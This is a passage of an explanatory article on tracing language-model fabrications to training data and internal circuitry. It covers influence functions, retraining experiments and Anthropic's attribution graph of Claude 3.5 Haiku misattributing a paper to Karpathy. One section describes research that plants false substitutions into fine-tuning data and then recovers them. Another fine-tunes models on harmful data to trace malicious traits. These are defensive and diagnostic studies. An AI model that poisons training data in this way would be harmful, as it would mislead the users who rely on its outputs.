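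Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving several of them passages from the 1950s articles to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. With GPT-3.5, the phrase made up the 17 most likely continuations of one passage, each 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The researchers also found the error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

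They then compared what developers had disclosed about the models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely reached the models through Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, based partly on an interview with one of the researchers, explains that they could reach this conclusion only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper.

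There is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned the phrase, since a model would be unlikely to put those three words together so consistently by chance. The evidence that it learned the phrase from Common Crawl is weaker. Snoswell and colleagues don't report finding the phrase there, and they note that most researchers outside large companies lack the computing resources to work with a collection of that size. Besides being trained on different data, GPT-3 has over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and larger models tend to memorise more rare text. BERT is also a poor comparison because it was trained to fill in missing words instead of continuing a passage.

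It also isn't clear which of the two errors GPT-3 learned the phrase from. Prompting with passages from the 1950s articles gives some evidence for the scanning error. But the Iranian papers predate GPT-3, so they could have been in its training data, and GPT-3 can't have been the source of the phrase in them. Later models have even more possible sources, because by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase, and there were also news articles about it.

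Language models may not explain all of the phrase's spread between papers either, because fraudulent authors can copy from one another. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the wording as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

The investigators had advantages that Willison lacked. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is such an odd phrase that a search for it returns little except the error and discussions of it, whereas the false jobs in Willison's case consist of ordinary words about real companies. The phrase's printed source also still exists, and its columns show how the words came together. As Freethink points out, the method works only for errors that somebody has already noticed.

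### Matching scattered words

Even if a fabricated sentence doesn't occur in the training data, its words may occur together there. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun and colleagues therefore look for subsequences, which are words or fragments of words that appear in the same order but not necessarily side by side.

In their main example, the model Olmo-7B writes about a successful singer born in New York, begins the name with "El", and completes it as "Elton John", who is English. Elvis Crespo would have been a correct completion. The researchers argue that "successful singer" and "El" together pointed strongly to Elton John, and that the model in effect ignored "born in New York". Elton John wrote songs for *The Lion King*, and when the researchers added a sentence saying that the singer never watched the film, "Elton John" became more likely, despite the "never".

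The researchers define the association between trigger words and false words as a logarithm:

association = log [ P(false words in the output, given the trigger words in the prompt) ÷ P(false words in the output) ]

An association of zero means the trigger makes no difference, and a positive one means it makes the false words more likely. If the subsequences in a prompt act independently, their associations add up, and the model tends to err when the total for the false answer exceeds the total for the correct one. Independence is a strong assumption, and Sun and colleagues offer this part as an intuition rather than a proof.

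To find the trigger for a particular error, the researchers make 512 versions of the prompt with random words replaced by similar ones, and record which versions still produce the error. They then build up the trigger from the prompt's tokens, one at a time, keeping the 20 best candidates at each step. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper from its web address and instead described the well-known paper that introduced the Adam training method. The trigger was mostly fragments of the address. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when those fragments were kept and the rest of the prompt was a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

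The main test measures how often an error returns when the researchers keep half of the prompt's tokens and replace the rest. When their method chose which tokens to keep, the same error returned 46.5% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% for Olmo-7B. Existing methods for scoring words in a prompt reached at most 19.8% and 27.5%. The results varied widely by kind of question. For Llama, the error returned 86.8% of the time on questions that ask for a number, where every other method also exceeded 50%, but 18.7% of the time on questions with a false premise.

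None of this requires the training data, but for Olmo-7B the researchers could also search its pretraining collection, Dolma, as about 400 million documents of 4,096 tokens each. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contained the false words. This share correlated with how often the trigger reproduced the error (0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

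This substantial correlation is evidence that the model's errors follow patterns in its training text. But it is based on co-occurrence, so a document counts even if the trigger and the false words are pages apart and unrelated. The method can suggest why a model wrote "Elton John" instead of another name, but it attributes the choice to every document in which the words occur together. The correlation also doesn't show what the model would have written if Ai2 had removed those documents.

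### Finding a source when the wording gives little help

Researchers can test a search method properly only if they know which source it should find. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) therefore had language models write 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about people, places and other things that don't exist, a collection they named FakeWiki. They trained nine openly available models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters each, on these articles. They then asked the models questions kept out of the training text, each of which could be answered with a short phrase from one of the articles.

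The test is to rank the articles so that a correct source is among the first ten. To make it harder, the researchers added an "anti-document" for each article, which covers the same subject in much of the same wording but omits or changes the facts needed for the answers. Paraphrases of the article count as correct sources, but anti-documents do not. The researchers also asked each question in several disguised forms.

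They compared eleven existing text-search methods with two of their own. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison between the answer and the model's internal activity when it reads each article. ScoringModel is a small neural network that learns from examples which articles support which answers. They trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often each method placed a correct source in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

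| Form of the question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Content words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Set inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

Li and colleagues gave the existing methods an advantage in this comparison by choosing the best of the eleven separately for each model and each form of question. One simple method, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, found a correct source at most 0.1% of the time on the two models with full results in the main text. Searching by meaning worked much better, but often only when the search used the question as well as the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B and plain questions, the best method that used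 only the answer succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the best that used both.

SteerFuse's results are limited evidence for the value of looking inside the model, because about 96% of its gain from combining the two signals came from text similarity. The internal signal helped mainly when the researchers had replaced the words of the question.

ScoringModel's success would be hard to repeat on an ordinary model, because ScoringModel was trained on thousands of answers whose sources the researchers already knew. It also had only a few thousand invented articles and their variants to choose from, while OLMoTrace searches billions of documents. Even with these advantages, it failed to identify the source for indirect questions more than 80% of the time.

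Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence of support, not a definitive claim about what caused an answer. For example, the training text in their own test seems to have included the anti-documents, some of which contain altered facts. If a model learned an altered fact from one of these documents and repeated it, the test would count a method as wrong for identifying that document as the source.

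FakeWiki also has a correct source for every question, so it can't be used to test how these methods would handle a fabricated fact. Li and colleagues leave calibrated confidence scores to future work. Such scores could warn a user when none of the top ten documents is likely to be a source.

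## Influence functions: tracing facts in models retrained without them

Unlike any of the methods that Li and colleagues compared, influence functions estimate an article's leave-one-out effect, meaning how the answer would change if the model were retrained without that article. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and in 2017 researchers began applying them to neural networks, which include language models.

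### From a deleted sentence to a formula

Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimize the average loss over all N training examples. The loss on an example is roughly how improbable it is under the model, and the gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. When the average loss is at its minimum, each example still pulls the parameters in some direction, but the examples' gradients add up to zero.

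Deleting an example removes its pull, so the lowest point moves. How far it moves depends on the strength of the lost pull and on how sharply the average loss curves. In a narrow valley a given pull makes little difference, and in a wide one it makes a lot. The Hessian, written H, records this curvature in a table with one row and one column per parameter. Dividing the pull by the curvature gives the movement, and for a table, dividing means multiplying by the inverse:

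change in parameters ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here z is the deleted example and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on it. The effect on one particular answer also depends on how sensitive that answer is to each parameter. If q is the query, meaning the prompt together with the answer under investigation, then:

change in loss on q ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

The superscript T turns the query gradient into a row, so the product is a single number. A positive number means the answer would become less probable without z, so z supported it. Researchers who only want to rank examples usually drop 1/N because it is the same for every example. The formula extrapolates linearly from the gradients at the current parameters, so it works best when deleting z changes little. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) gives the full derivation.

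### A guess that depends on ten sentences

Suppose a model's entire training text is ten sentences, each naming a different athlete's sport. Six name basketball, three name football and one names tennis. When asked about an athlete who isn't in that text, the model follows these frequencies and gives basketball a probability of 0.60.

The formula is easy to apply here if the model has a single parameter p, the probability of basketball for an unseen name. The loss on a basketball sentence is −ln p, and its slope at p = 0.60 is −1/0.60, or −1.67. The curvature of the average loss at that point is 0.6/0.6² + 0.4/0.4², or 4.17. Deleting one basketball sentence should therefore change p by (1/10) × (−1.67/4.17), or −0.04, which brings it to 0.56. Retraining on the remaining nine sentences gives p = 5/9, which also rounds to 0.56, so the model still guesses basketball.

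All six basketball sentences get the same score, so none of them is more responsible for the guess than the others. The guess switches to football only after four of them are removed, no matter which four. Adding up the six individual estimates is misleading, because the total predicts that p would fall to 0.36 if all six were removed, but a model trained on the other four sentences would never guess basketball.

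Now suppose the tennis sentence is about the athlete in the question, and the model can remember names. It answers "tennis", but without that sentence it would guess "basketball", so the sentence is the source of the answer in the strictest sense.

A fabricated fact may resemble the basketball guess, which depends on many documents but not on any particular one. In a real training set, small differences in wording and length would be enough to put one of the basketball sentences at the top of the ranking.

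### Approximations and broken assumptions

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, too many to store or invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a study from the IT University of Copenhagen, compares three ways around this problem, all using compressed gradients. Gradient similarity, or GradSim, ignores curvature and scores a training example by how closely its gradient aligns with the query's. TrackStar estimates the curvature from how the gradients of training examples and queries vary together. K-FAC, in theory the most faithful of the three, replaces the curvature of each linear layer with a product of two much smaller matrices.

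Even an exact influence calculation would rely on assumptions that don't hold for language models. The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. But neural networks have many sets of parameters that fit the training text about equally well, and developers usually stop training early.

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with actual retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and poorly for neural networks. Part of the mismatch arises because the formula describes continued training from the finished model, while a true leave-one-out test starts again from random parameters and may reach different final ones. Another part comes from damping, a small constant that researchers add to the Hessian so that they can invert it. Damping has the same effect as penalising any movement away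 from the current parameters. If the original training stopped early, a retrained model may also differ mainly because it trained for longer. For most of the networks, the errors from linear extrapolation and approximate arithmetic were at least ten times smaller than these.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate how the finished model would change if someone pushed it to fit one example less well while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. They call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function, and later work has adopted it, including *Steering by Influence* (2026). It can help identify influential or mislabelled examples, but it differs from the leave-one-out effect, the change from retraining without the example, which someone looking for the source of a fabricated fact usually wants to know. In *Data Attribution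 Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues warn that an estimate for one kind of change to the data doesn't justify conclusions about another.

Retraining isn't a fixed standard either, because results vary between training runs, as described earlier. In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues repeated the same portion of training from the same starting parameters, with the same documents in the same order, and still got different results. They attribute this to noise from splitting the work across processors.

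### What early rankings looked like

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Grosse and colleagues, was the first paper to apply influence functions to large language models. It used damping and a version of K-FAC. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues read the top-ranked passages and found that the scores depended more on surface features than on meaning. Some evidence suggests that the top-ranked passages become more abstract as models grow.

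Later researchers checked whether the top-ranked passages stated the fact. Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar in 2025. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Chang's team found it worse at retrieving passages that state or imply a fact than BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses. Sindlinger and colleagues also report that Ruis and colleagues (2025), using models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, found supporting documents among the top 500 for only 30 to 55% of factual queries.

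These results could mean that influence functions miss the true causes, or that the true causes often don't state the fact. Matlin and colleagues favour the second explanation for Chang's work, in which influential passages supported an answer by making its names or type of relation more familiar. They add that tracing studies tend to find support resembling memorisation for knowledge and support resembling generalisation for reasoning. A guessed fact looks like knowledge but may be closer to reasoning. Researchers can't separate the two explanations from influence rankings alone. They have to retrain the model without some sentences to find out which ones it needed.

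### Models trained with and without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues did this by training pairs of models. They began with BEAR, a test of 7,731 facts, each linking two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each fact, the model ranks between 5 and 60 possible answers. It counts as knowing the fact only if it ranks the right answer first in three different wordings.

The first model in each pair trained on a full collection of text, either English Wikipedia or a part of Common Corpus, which consists of openly licensed documents. Sindlinger and colleagues considered only facts whose two entities were named together in at least ten sentences of the collection. For each such fact that the first model had learned, they removed every sentence naming both entities. They also removed sentences naming only one of the two, but kept them if that entity had at least 30,000 mentions, because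 deleting every sentence about France, for example, would have changed the collection too much. The second model trained on the remaining text.

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 5.6 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Facts with enough support | 601 | 3,221 |
| Accuracy on these facts, full text | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy after removal | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts known before and not after | 52 | 261 |
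| Best precision in the top ten | 35% | 26% |

Accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points because the models retrained without the removed sentences gained some facts while losing more. Judging by the percentages, the full Common Corpus model knew about 113 of the supported facts. The retrained model failed on 52 of these (46%) but got about 30 others right that the full model had got wrong. On Wikipedia, the retrained model lost 261 of about 660 facts and gained roughly 160.

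Sindlinger and colleagues explain the gains as a side effect of the multiple-choice format. A model trained without sentences about Warsaw, for example, is less likely to choose "Warsaw" when asked about other capitals, so it may correctly choose "Prague" for the Czech Republic. The gains could also be due to chance. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and the two models in a pair started with the same random parameters but read their sentences in different orders. Without a second model trained on the full text, nobody can tell how many facts a model would have gained or lost even with no sentences removed.

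The next test was whether influence functions could find the removed evidence for the 52 and 261 facts that had disappeared. Searching the whole collection would have taken too much computation, so the search for each fact covered 5 million sentences plus the evidence for that fact. Each sentence's score was its influence on the correct statement minus its influence on a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". Top-ten precision is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that name both entities in the fact. A perfect method could have reached 100%, since every fact had at least ten such sentences.

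TrackStar did best on facts, followed closely by K-FAC and then by GradSim. BM25 scored lower than all three, but the scoring put it at a disadvantage. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves little except the word "France", so BM25 couldn't distinguish a sentence about both places from one about France alone. It improved substantially when it had only the correct statement to match.

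With K-FAC and Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a name more weight in a very short sentence. Between 2 and 13% contained a phrase like "capital of" but neither entity. They link hallucination to this reliance on text that doesn't express the fact.

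A sentence that names one entity is not necessarily a wrong result. For less common entities, such sentences were among those removed from the second model's training data, but they didn't count as hits. Seeing "France" very often may also help a model choose among countries, for the same reason that "basketball" wins among the ten athletes. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't remove the top-ranked sentences and train a third model to test this.

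The results come from versions of GPT-2, a 2019 architecture, and much larger models might produce different rankings. The queries were all true statements that the full model had learned, so the 35% and 26% figures apply to cases where the evidence exists and removing it seems to matter. There is no comparable figure for a false claim with no matching source.

### Evidence that does not state the answer

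Experiments on grammar give a better idea of whether indirect evidence matters. In the Yale University study *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find sentences that support a grammatical rule without being examples of it. For each of 15 rules, they removed the 60,000 most influential such sentences, about 2.5% of the training text, and retrained. Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. This extra drop appeared for every rule in all five models they trained. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less.

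Removing the indirect evidence for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, but on other rules by only 0.3. This is good evidence that influence functions can identify text that helps a model learn something without stating it, at least when researchers treat that text as a large group. Grammar may be an easy case, because one rule applies to millions of sentences.

Influence rankings don't always pass this kind of test. Matlin and colleagues describe how Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced a small model's toxic language to its training documents. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general ability. Coalson and colleagues did much better when they scored individual tokens and discouraged the model from learning the worst clusters of them.

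### Facts learned without their sentences

More than half of the facts in the Copenhagen experiment survived the removal of their evidence, and other researchers have found similar results. Nadkarni and colleagues tested two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, early in pretraining. They chose facts that a model had just learned, went back to the previous saved version, and replaced every document in the next batch of data that contained both names in the fact, such as "Paris" and "France". Then they repeated that stretch of training five times.

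Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but remained 30.7 to 66.5 points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned either name, which meant altering 17.3 to 43.7% of the batch. One explanation is that the models had already seen the two names together in earlier batches, which they left unchanged. Another is that a model can connect two names through a chain of documents.

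They also tried harder multiple-choice questions, where searching for two names wouldn't work. This time they replaced the documents that BM25 ranked highest. On one set of exam questions that the 7-billion-parameter model had just learned, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 46.8%. Replacing documents found by a neural search method reduced it to 57.1%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 26.9%. Word matching can therefore find documents that contribute to an answer, even though it measures only similarity. Here too, the remaining documents were enough for many correct answers.

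*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on how facts carry over between languages. The researchers removed all mentions of a fact's subject from the training data, because removing only the sentences that mentioned both entities did not guarantee that the model had never seen the fact. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text barely changed accuracy.

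Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, removed nothing. They trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted how often the two entities in each BEAR fact shared a sentence. They then fitted a curve to the results:

chance of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

In this formula, x is the number of shared sentences and α describes how efficiently each model learns. When x is zero, the chance of a correct answer is 12%, compared with a few per cent for a random choice among the options. To explain the difference, Christoph and colleagues suggest that their search missed some sentences, or that the models learned from related facts or made educated guesses.

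Educated guesses matter most for understanding fabricated facts. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), by Elazar and colleagues, describes two behaviors that would produce them. A model may name whatever occurs most often with the subject, regardless of what is asked about it, or whatever occurs most often with the phrasing, regardless of the subject. The ten-sentence model does the second when it answers "basketball". Elazar and colleagues found significant effects of both in 32 models, but they inferred these from existing data without retraining.

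A test like BEAR counts lucky guesses as correct, which may be one reason removing the evidence lowers accuracy so little. The same way of guessing would produce wrong answers about other subjects, and deleting any single document would do little to prevent them.

### Recovering planted errors

Influence functions have worked much better when researchers put the false statements into the training data themselves. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto planted errors in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) and compared each training example's influence on a faulty output with its influence on a corrected version. Wu, Pang and colleagues developed this idea further in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (2024).

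Wu and colleagues altered some of the summaries in a dataset of about 204,000 summarized news articles. They replaced "England" with "China" half the time it appeared in a summary, and made three similar swaps with other places. The altered examples made up about 2% of the data. They then fine-tuned three openly available models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on this data and collected summaries in which the models made the same substitutions. The task was to find the altered examples.

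Of the 500 examples that the paper's own method ranked highest, between 62.6 and 71.2% contained the right swap, depending on the model and the swap. BM25 came next, with 34.8 to 50.8%. None of the three existing methods that use gradients or changes in loss exceeded 32.6%.

Wu and colleagues got most of the improvement by subtracting each example's influence in the model before fine-tuning from its influence afterwards. Without this subtraction, the share for the England–China swap on one model fell from 71% to 15.8%. Averaging the scores over several stages of training also helped, but less.

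This result is convincing for errors that enter during fine-tuning. If a company's assistant begins repeating a false claim after an update, its developers can compare it with the model from before the update and search a limited set of new examples. They can't make that comparison for an error from pretraining, because no earlier model has general knowledge of language and lacks only the suspect text. The planted errors were also certain to have a source, since the model learned to write "China" for "England" from thousands of altered summaries. A model that assigns a sport to an unknown man may have seen no false statement at all.

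### Newer methods and claims with no source

Two methods from 2026 address weaknesses of the standard formula. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that measuring influence on a single output favours training examples that share its words. They replace the query gradient with the gradient of a concept's activity. A concept here is a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers have linked to something such as flattery or malice. The scores then show which training examples strengthen the concept, whatever words they contain.

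Kowal and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned on data that was half harmless and half harmful, including bad medical advice and insecure code. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and measured how malicious the new model's answers were. In the main comparison, Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. A simpler version only compares the model's internal activity on each example with the concept. It took 57 seconds instead of 1,161 seconds for 1,000 examples, and was often about as good as ordinary influence functions.

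This could help explain why a model answers when it could decline. If researchers had a direction for recognising a familiar name, they could look for the training examples that strengthen it. But Kowal and colleagues studied general traits in fine-tuned models, not facts. "Plays pickleball" is also a less suitable target than malice, because a direction for pickleball would lead researchers to training examples about pickleball, and the puzzle is why the model connected the sport with Batkin.

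*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) traces answers to training examples without using parameter gradients. It divides the training data into many overlapping subsets and, for each one, learns a small adjustment to the model's internal activity that imitates the effect of training on that subset. For a new query, it applies the adjustments one at a time and records how the answer's probability changes. It then looks for a short list of training examples that would account for the whole pattern of changes, much as a doctor might identify an allergy from a patient's reactions to many different meals.

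Dagli and colleagues report that STRIDE predicts the effects of removing data from pretraining better than earlier methods do, and is more than 12 times as fast as the best of them. In their opening example, which is close to a fabricated fact, OLMo-2-7B wrote a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, with the right structure but faulty algebra. STRIDE traced the structure to training documents with proofs about the square root and the cube root of 3. If that is right, the model took the form of its false argument from correct documents, but those documents don't explain why the algebra went wrong.

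The method depends on two assumptions that may not hold for a guess. One is that the effects of separate examples add up. With the ten athletes, adding the effects predicted a probability of 0.36 for basketball when the true value was zero. The other is that only a few examples matter. In their largest test, Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets and 11.4 million training examples. By their rule of thumb, identifying 50 influential examples takes about 617 subsets, and identifying 5,000 takes nearly 39,000. A guess based on all the training text about sport could easily depend on more than 5,000 examples. STRIDE would still return a short list, because its calculation favours short lists.

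Scoring whole datasets might work better for a guess with diffuse origins. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to tag each answer with the dataset it came from, and the tags were right about 96% of the time. However, there were only five datasets, on subjects as different as medicine and invented authors, and a separate, smaller model that sorted the answers by dataset did slightly better. The tags may therefore reflect what an answer is about rather than what caused it. They also cannot show that none of the datasets was responsible.

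The other methods share this limitation, since they always rank some example first, even when the question is about a person who doesn't exist. A high score doesn't prove that the example is a real source, because scores depend on the length of the gradients and on how researchers scale them. Many examples may also score about the same even when there is a real source, because poor approximations could shrink the differences between it and the other examples.

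Dai and colleagues' comparison for grammar could be adapted to fabricated facts. Researchers would retrain a model several times without the documents ranked highest for a false claim, and several times without random documents of a similar kind. If the claim disappeared only when the highest-ranked documents were removed, that would be good evidence that they were its source. If it survived in both groups, or was replaced by another fabrication equally often in both, the ranking would not have identified the source. For the Batkin claim, the random documents would also have to be about sport. Otherwise, the test might show only that a model must be trained on text about pickleball to be able to name the sport.

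## Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it names a paper the author did not write

Retraining can show that a claim depended on certain documents, but not how the finished model got from a question to a false answer. Researchers at Anthropic have traced part of that computation for one false answer by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model the company released in October 2024.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model to name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", one of the most famous papers in the field, but Karpathy was not an author of it. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, the model apologised and replied that it could not confidently name a paper of his.

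Once the model had started to answer, a famous deep learning paper was a sensible guess. Lindsey and colleagues mainly wanted to know why it answered about Karpathy at all when it declined to answer about Batson.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It passes text through a stack of layers, keeping a long list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to. Each layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately using many simple units called neurons.

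Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using units that are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs while keeping almost all of its units inactive at any moment. This limit on active units pushes each one to specialise. The units are called features, and the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them, of which roughly a hundred are active at a typical token.

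Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active. They might label a feature "can't answer" if it is active where an assistant says it lacks the information to respond. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such labels are usually too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active.

The imitation is also imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. (They left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted very confidently.) To study a particular prompt, they add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder missed. They also record the original model's attention to each token and hold it fixed. The corrected imitation then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute that output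 by different steps.

With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simple arithmetic:

input to a feature = sum of (activity of each earlier node × weight of its connection)

A feature's total input is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which are other features, the tokens of the prompt and the error nodes. The feature becomes active if this sum exceeds a threshold. Each contribution is an arrow in the attribution graph, and a negative contribution means that the earlier node suppresses the feature. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

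For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its graph has a path from features for Dallas, through features for Texas, to features that promote the word "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this path by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They steered the original model, so the result is evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself and not just about the imitation.

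### Declining by default

Before looking at Karpathy, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name Michael Batkin's sport in one word, and it apologised. They built a graph for the first token of the apology. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards apologising. Much of the input to the "can't answer" features came directly from features that are active in almost any conversation between a human and an assistant. They conclude that the model declines by default and answers only when something switches the "can't answer" features off. A group of "unknown name" features also strengthened the "can't answer" features, and these too seem to come on by default whenever a name appears.

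The researchers then asked the model the same question about Michael Jordan, and it answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker than before. In the graph, features for Jordan activated a group of "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. Separately, features for Jordan promoted the word "basketball", and the word "sport" in the question promoted the names of sports.

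Steering largely confirmed this account. When Lindsey and colleagues raised the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which is an odd but plausible way to express uncertainty in a single word.

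### A familiar name and an unfamiliar fact

The Batson question produced much the same graph as the Batkin question. The "can't answer" features were active, and none of the "known answer" features were. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model made up an answer, and the effect increased with the strength of the steering.

On the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were active without steering, though more weakly than for Jordan. They suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially weakened the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model declined to answer.

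The sums below use invented numbers to show how even weak recognition could make this difference. Suppose the "can't answer" features activate when their total input exceeds 4.

| Input to the "can't answer" features | Batson | Karpathy | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the conversational format | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| From "unknown name" features | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| From "known answer" features | 0 | −4 | −8 |
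| Total | 9 | 3 | −2 |

Only Batson's total is above the threshold of 4, so the model declines only for him. Karpathy's name provides half as much suppression as Jordan's, but that is enough to keep his total below the threshold. If researchers removed the suppression, Karpathy's total would rise and the model would decline for him too.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model answered because Karpathy's name was familiar, in effect wrongly guessing that it could correctly name one of his papers. They are unsure whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or only an estimate of what it is likely to know about a given person.

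The steering result is the best evidence for this explanation because steering changed the response to the same question that had produced the false answer. A graph alone would have shown that the features were active and connected in the imitation, but not that they affected Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

### Known and unknown entities in Gemma and Llama

Lindsey and colleagues built on *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which had found similar features in openly available models. That study used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder reproduces its own input, while a transcoder reproduces what the MLP computes from its input, so transcoders are better suited to tracing how one feature leads to another.

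Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models to supply facts about each. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded everything in between. For every feature, they then calculated a separation score:

separation score = share of unknown entities on which the feature is active − share of known entities on which it is active

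A feature active on 90% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. Reversing the subtraction gives a score for features that detect known entities. The researchers wanted features that worked for any kind of entity, so they calculated separate scores for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the best feature for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best feature for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

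To test whether these features affected the model's behaviour, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown entities to Google's chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The model declined some of them without steering, and almost all of them when the researchers raised the unknown-entity feature. Steering with the same feature also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model's parameters so that no layer could write to that feature's direction, it declined far less often. The patterns were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

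The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, which suggests that post-training made use of something already there.

This is good evidence that a feature for unfamiliar names can make a model decline to answer. But the Karpathy explanation also depends on the opposite effect, that recognising a name makes the model answer. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player named Wilson Brown.

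Ferrando and colleagues also classified entities, not individual questions, as known or unknown. A player counted as known if the model got two facts about him right, even if it got the others wrong. Their known-entity feature should therefore be active on a famous person's name whether or not the model can answer the question, as seems to have happened with Karpathy. They found other features, apparently related to uncertainty, that helped predict whether an answer would be wrong. So even when a model recognizes a name, it may contain some information that a particular answer is unreliable.

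### Why the ImageNet paper?

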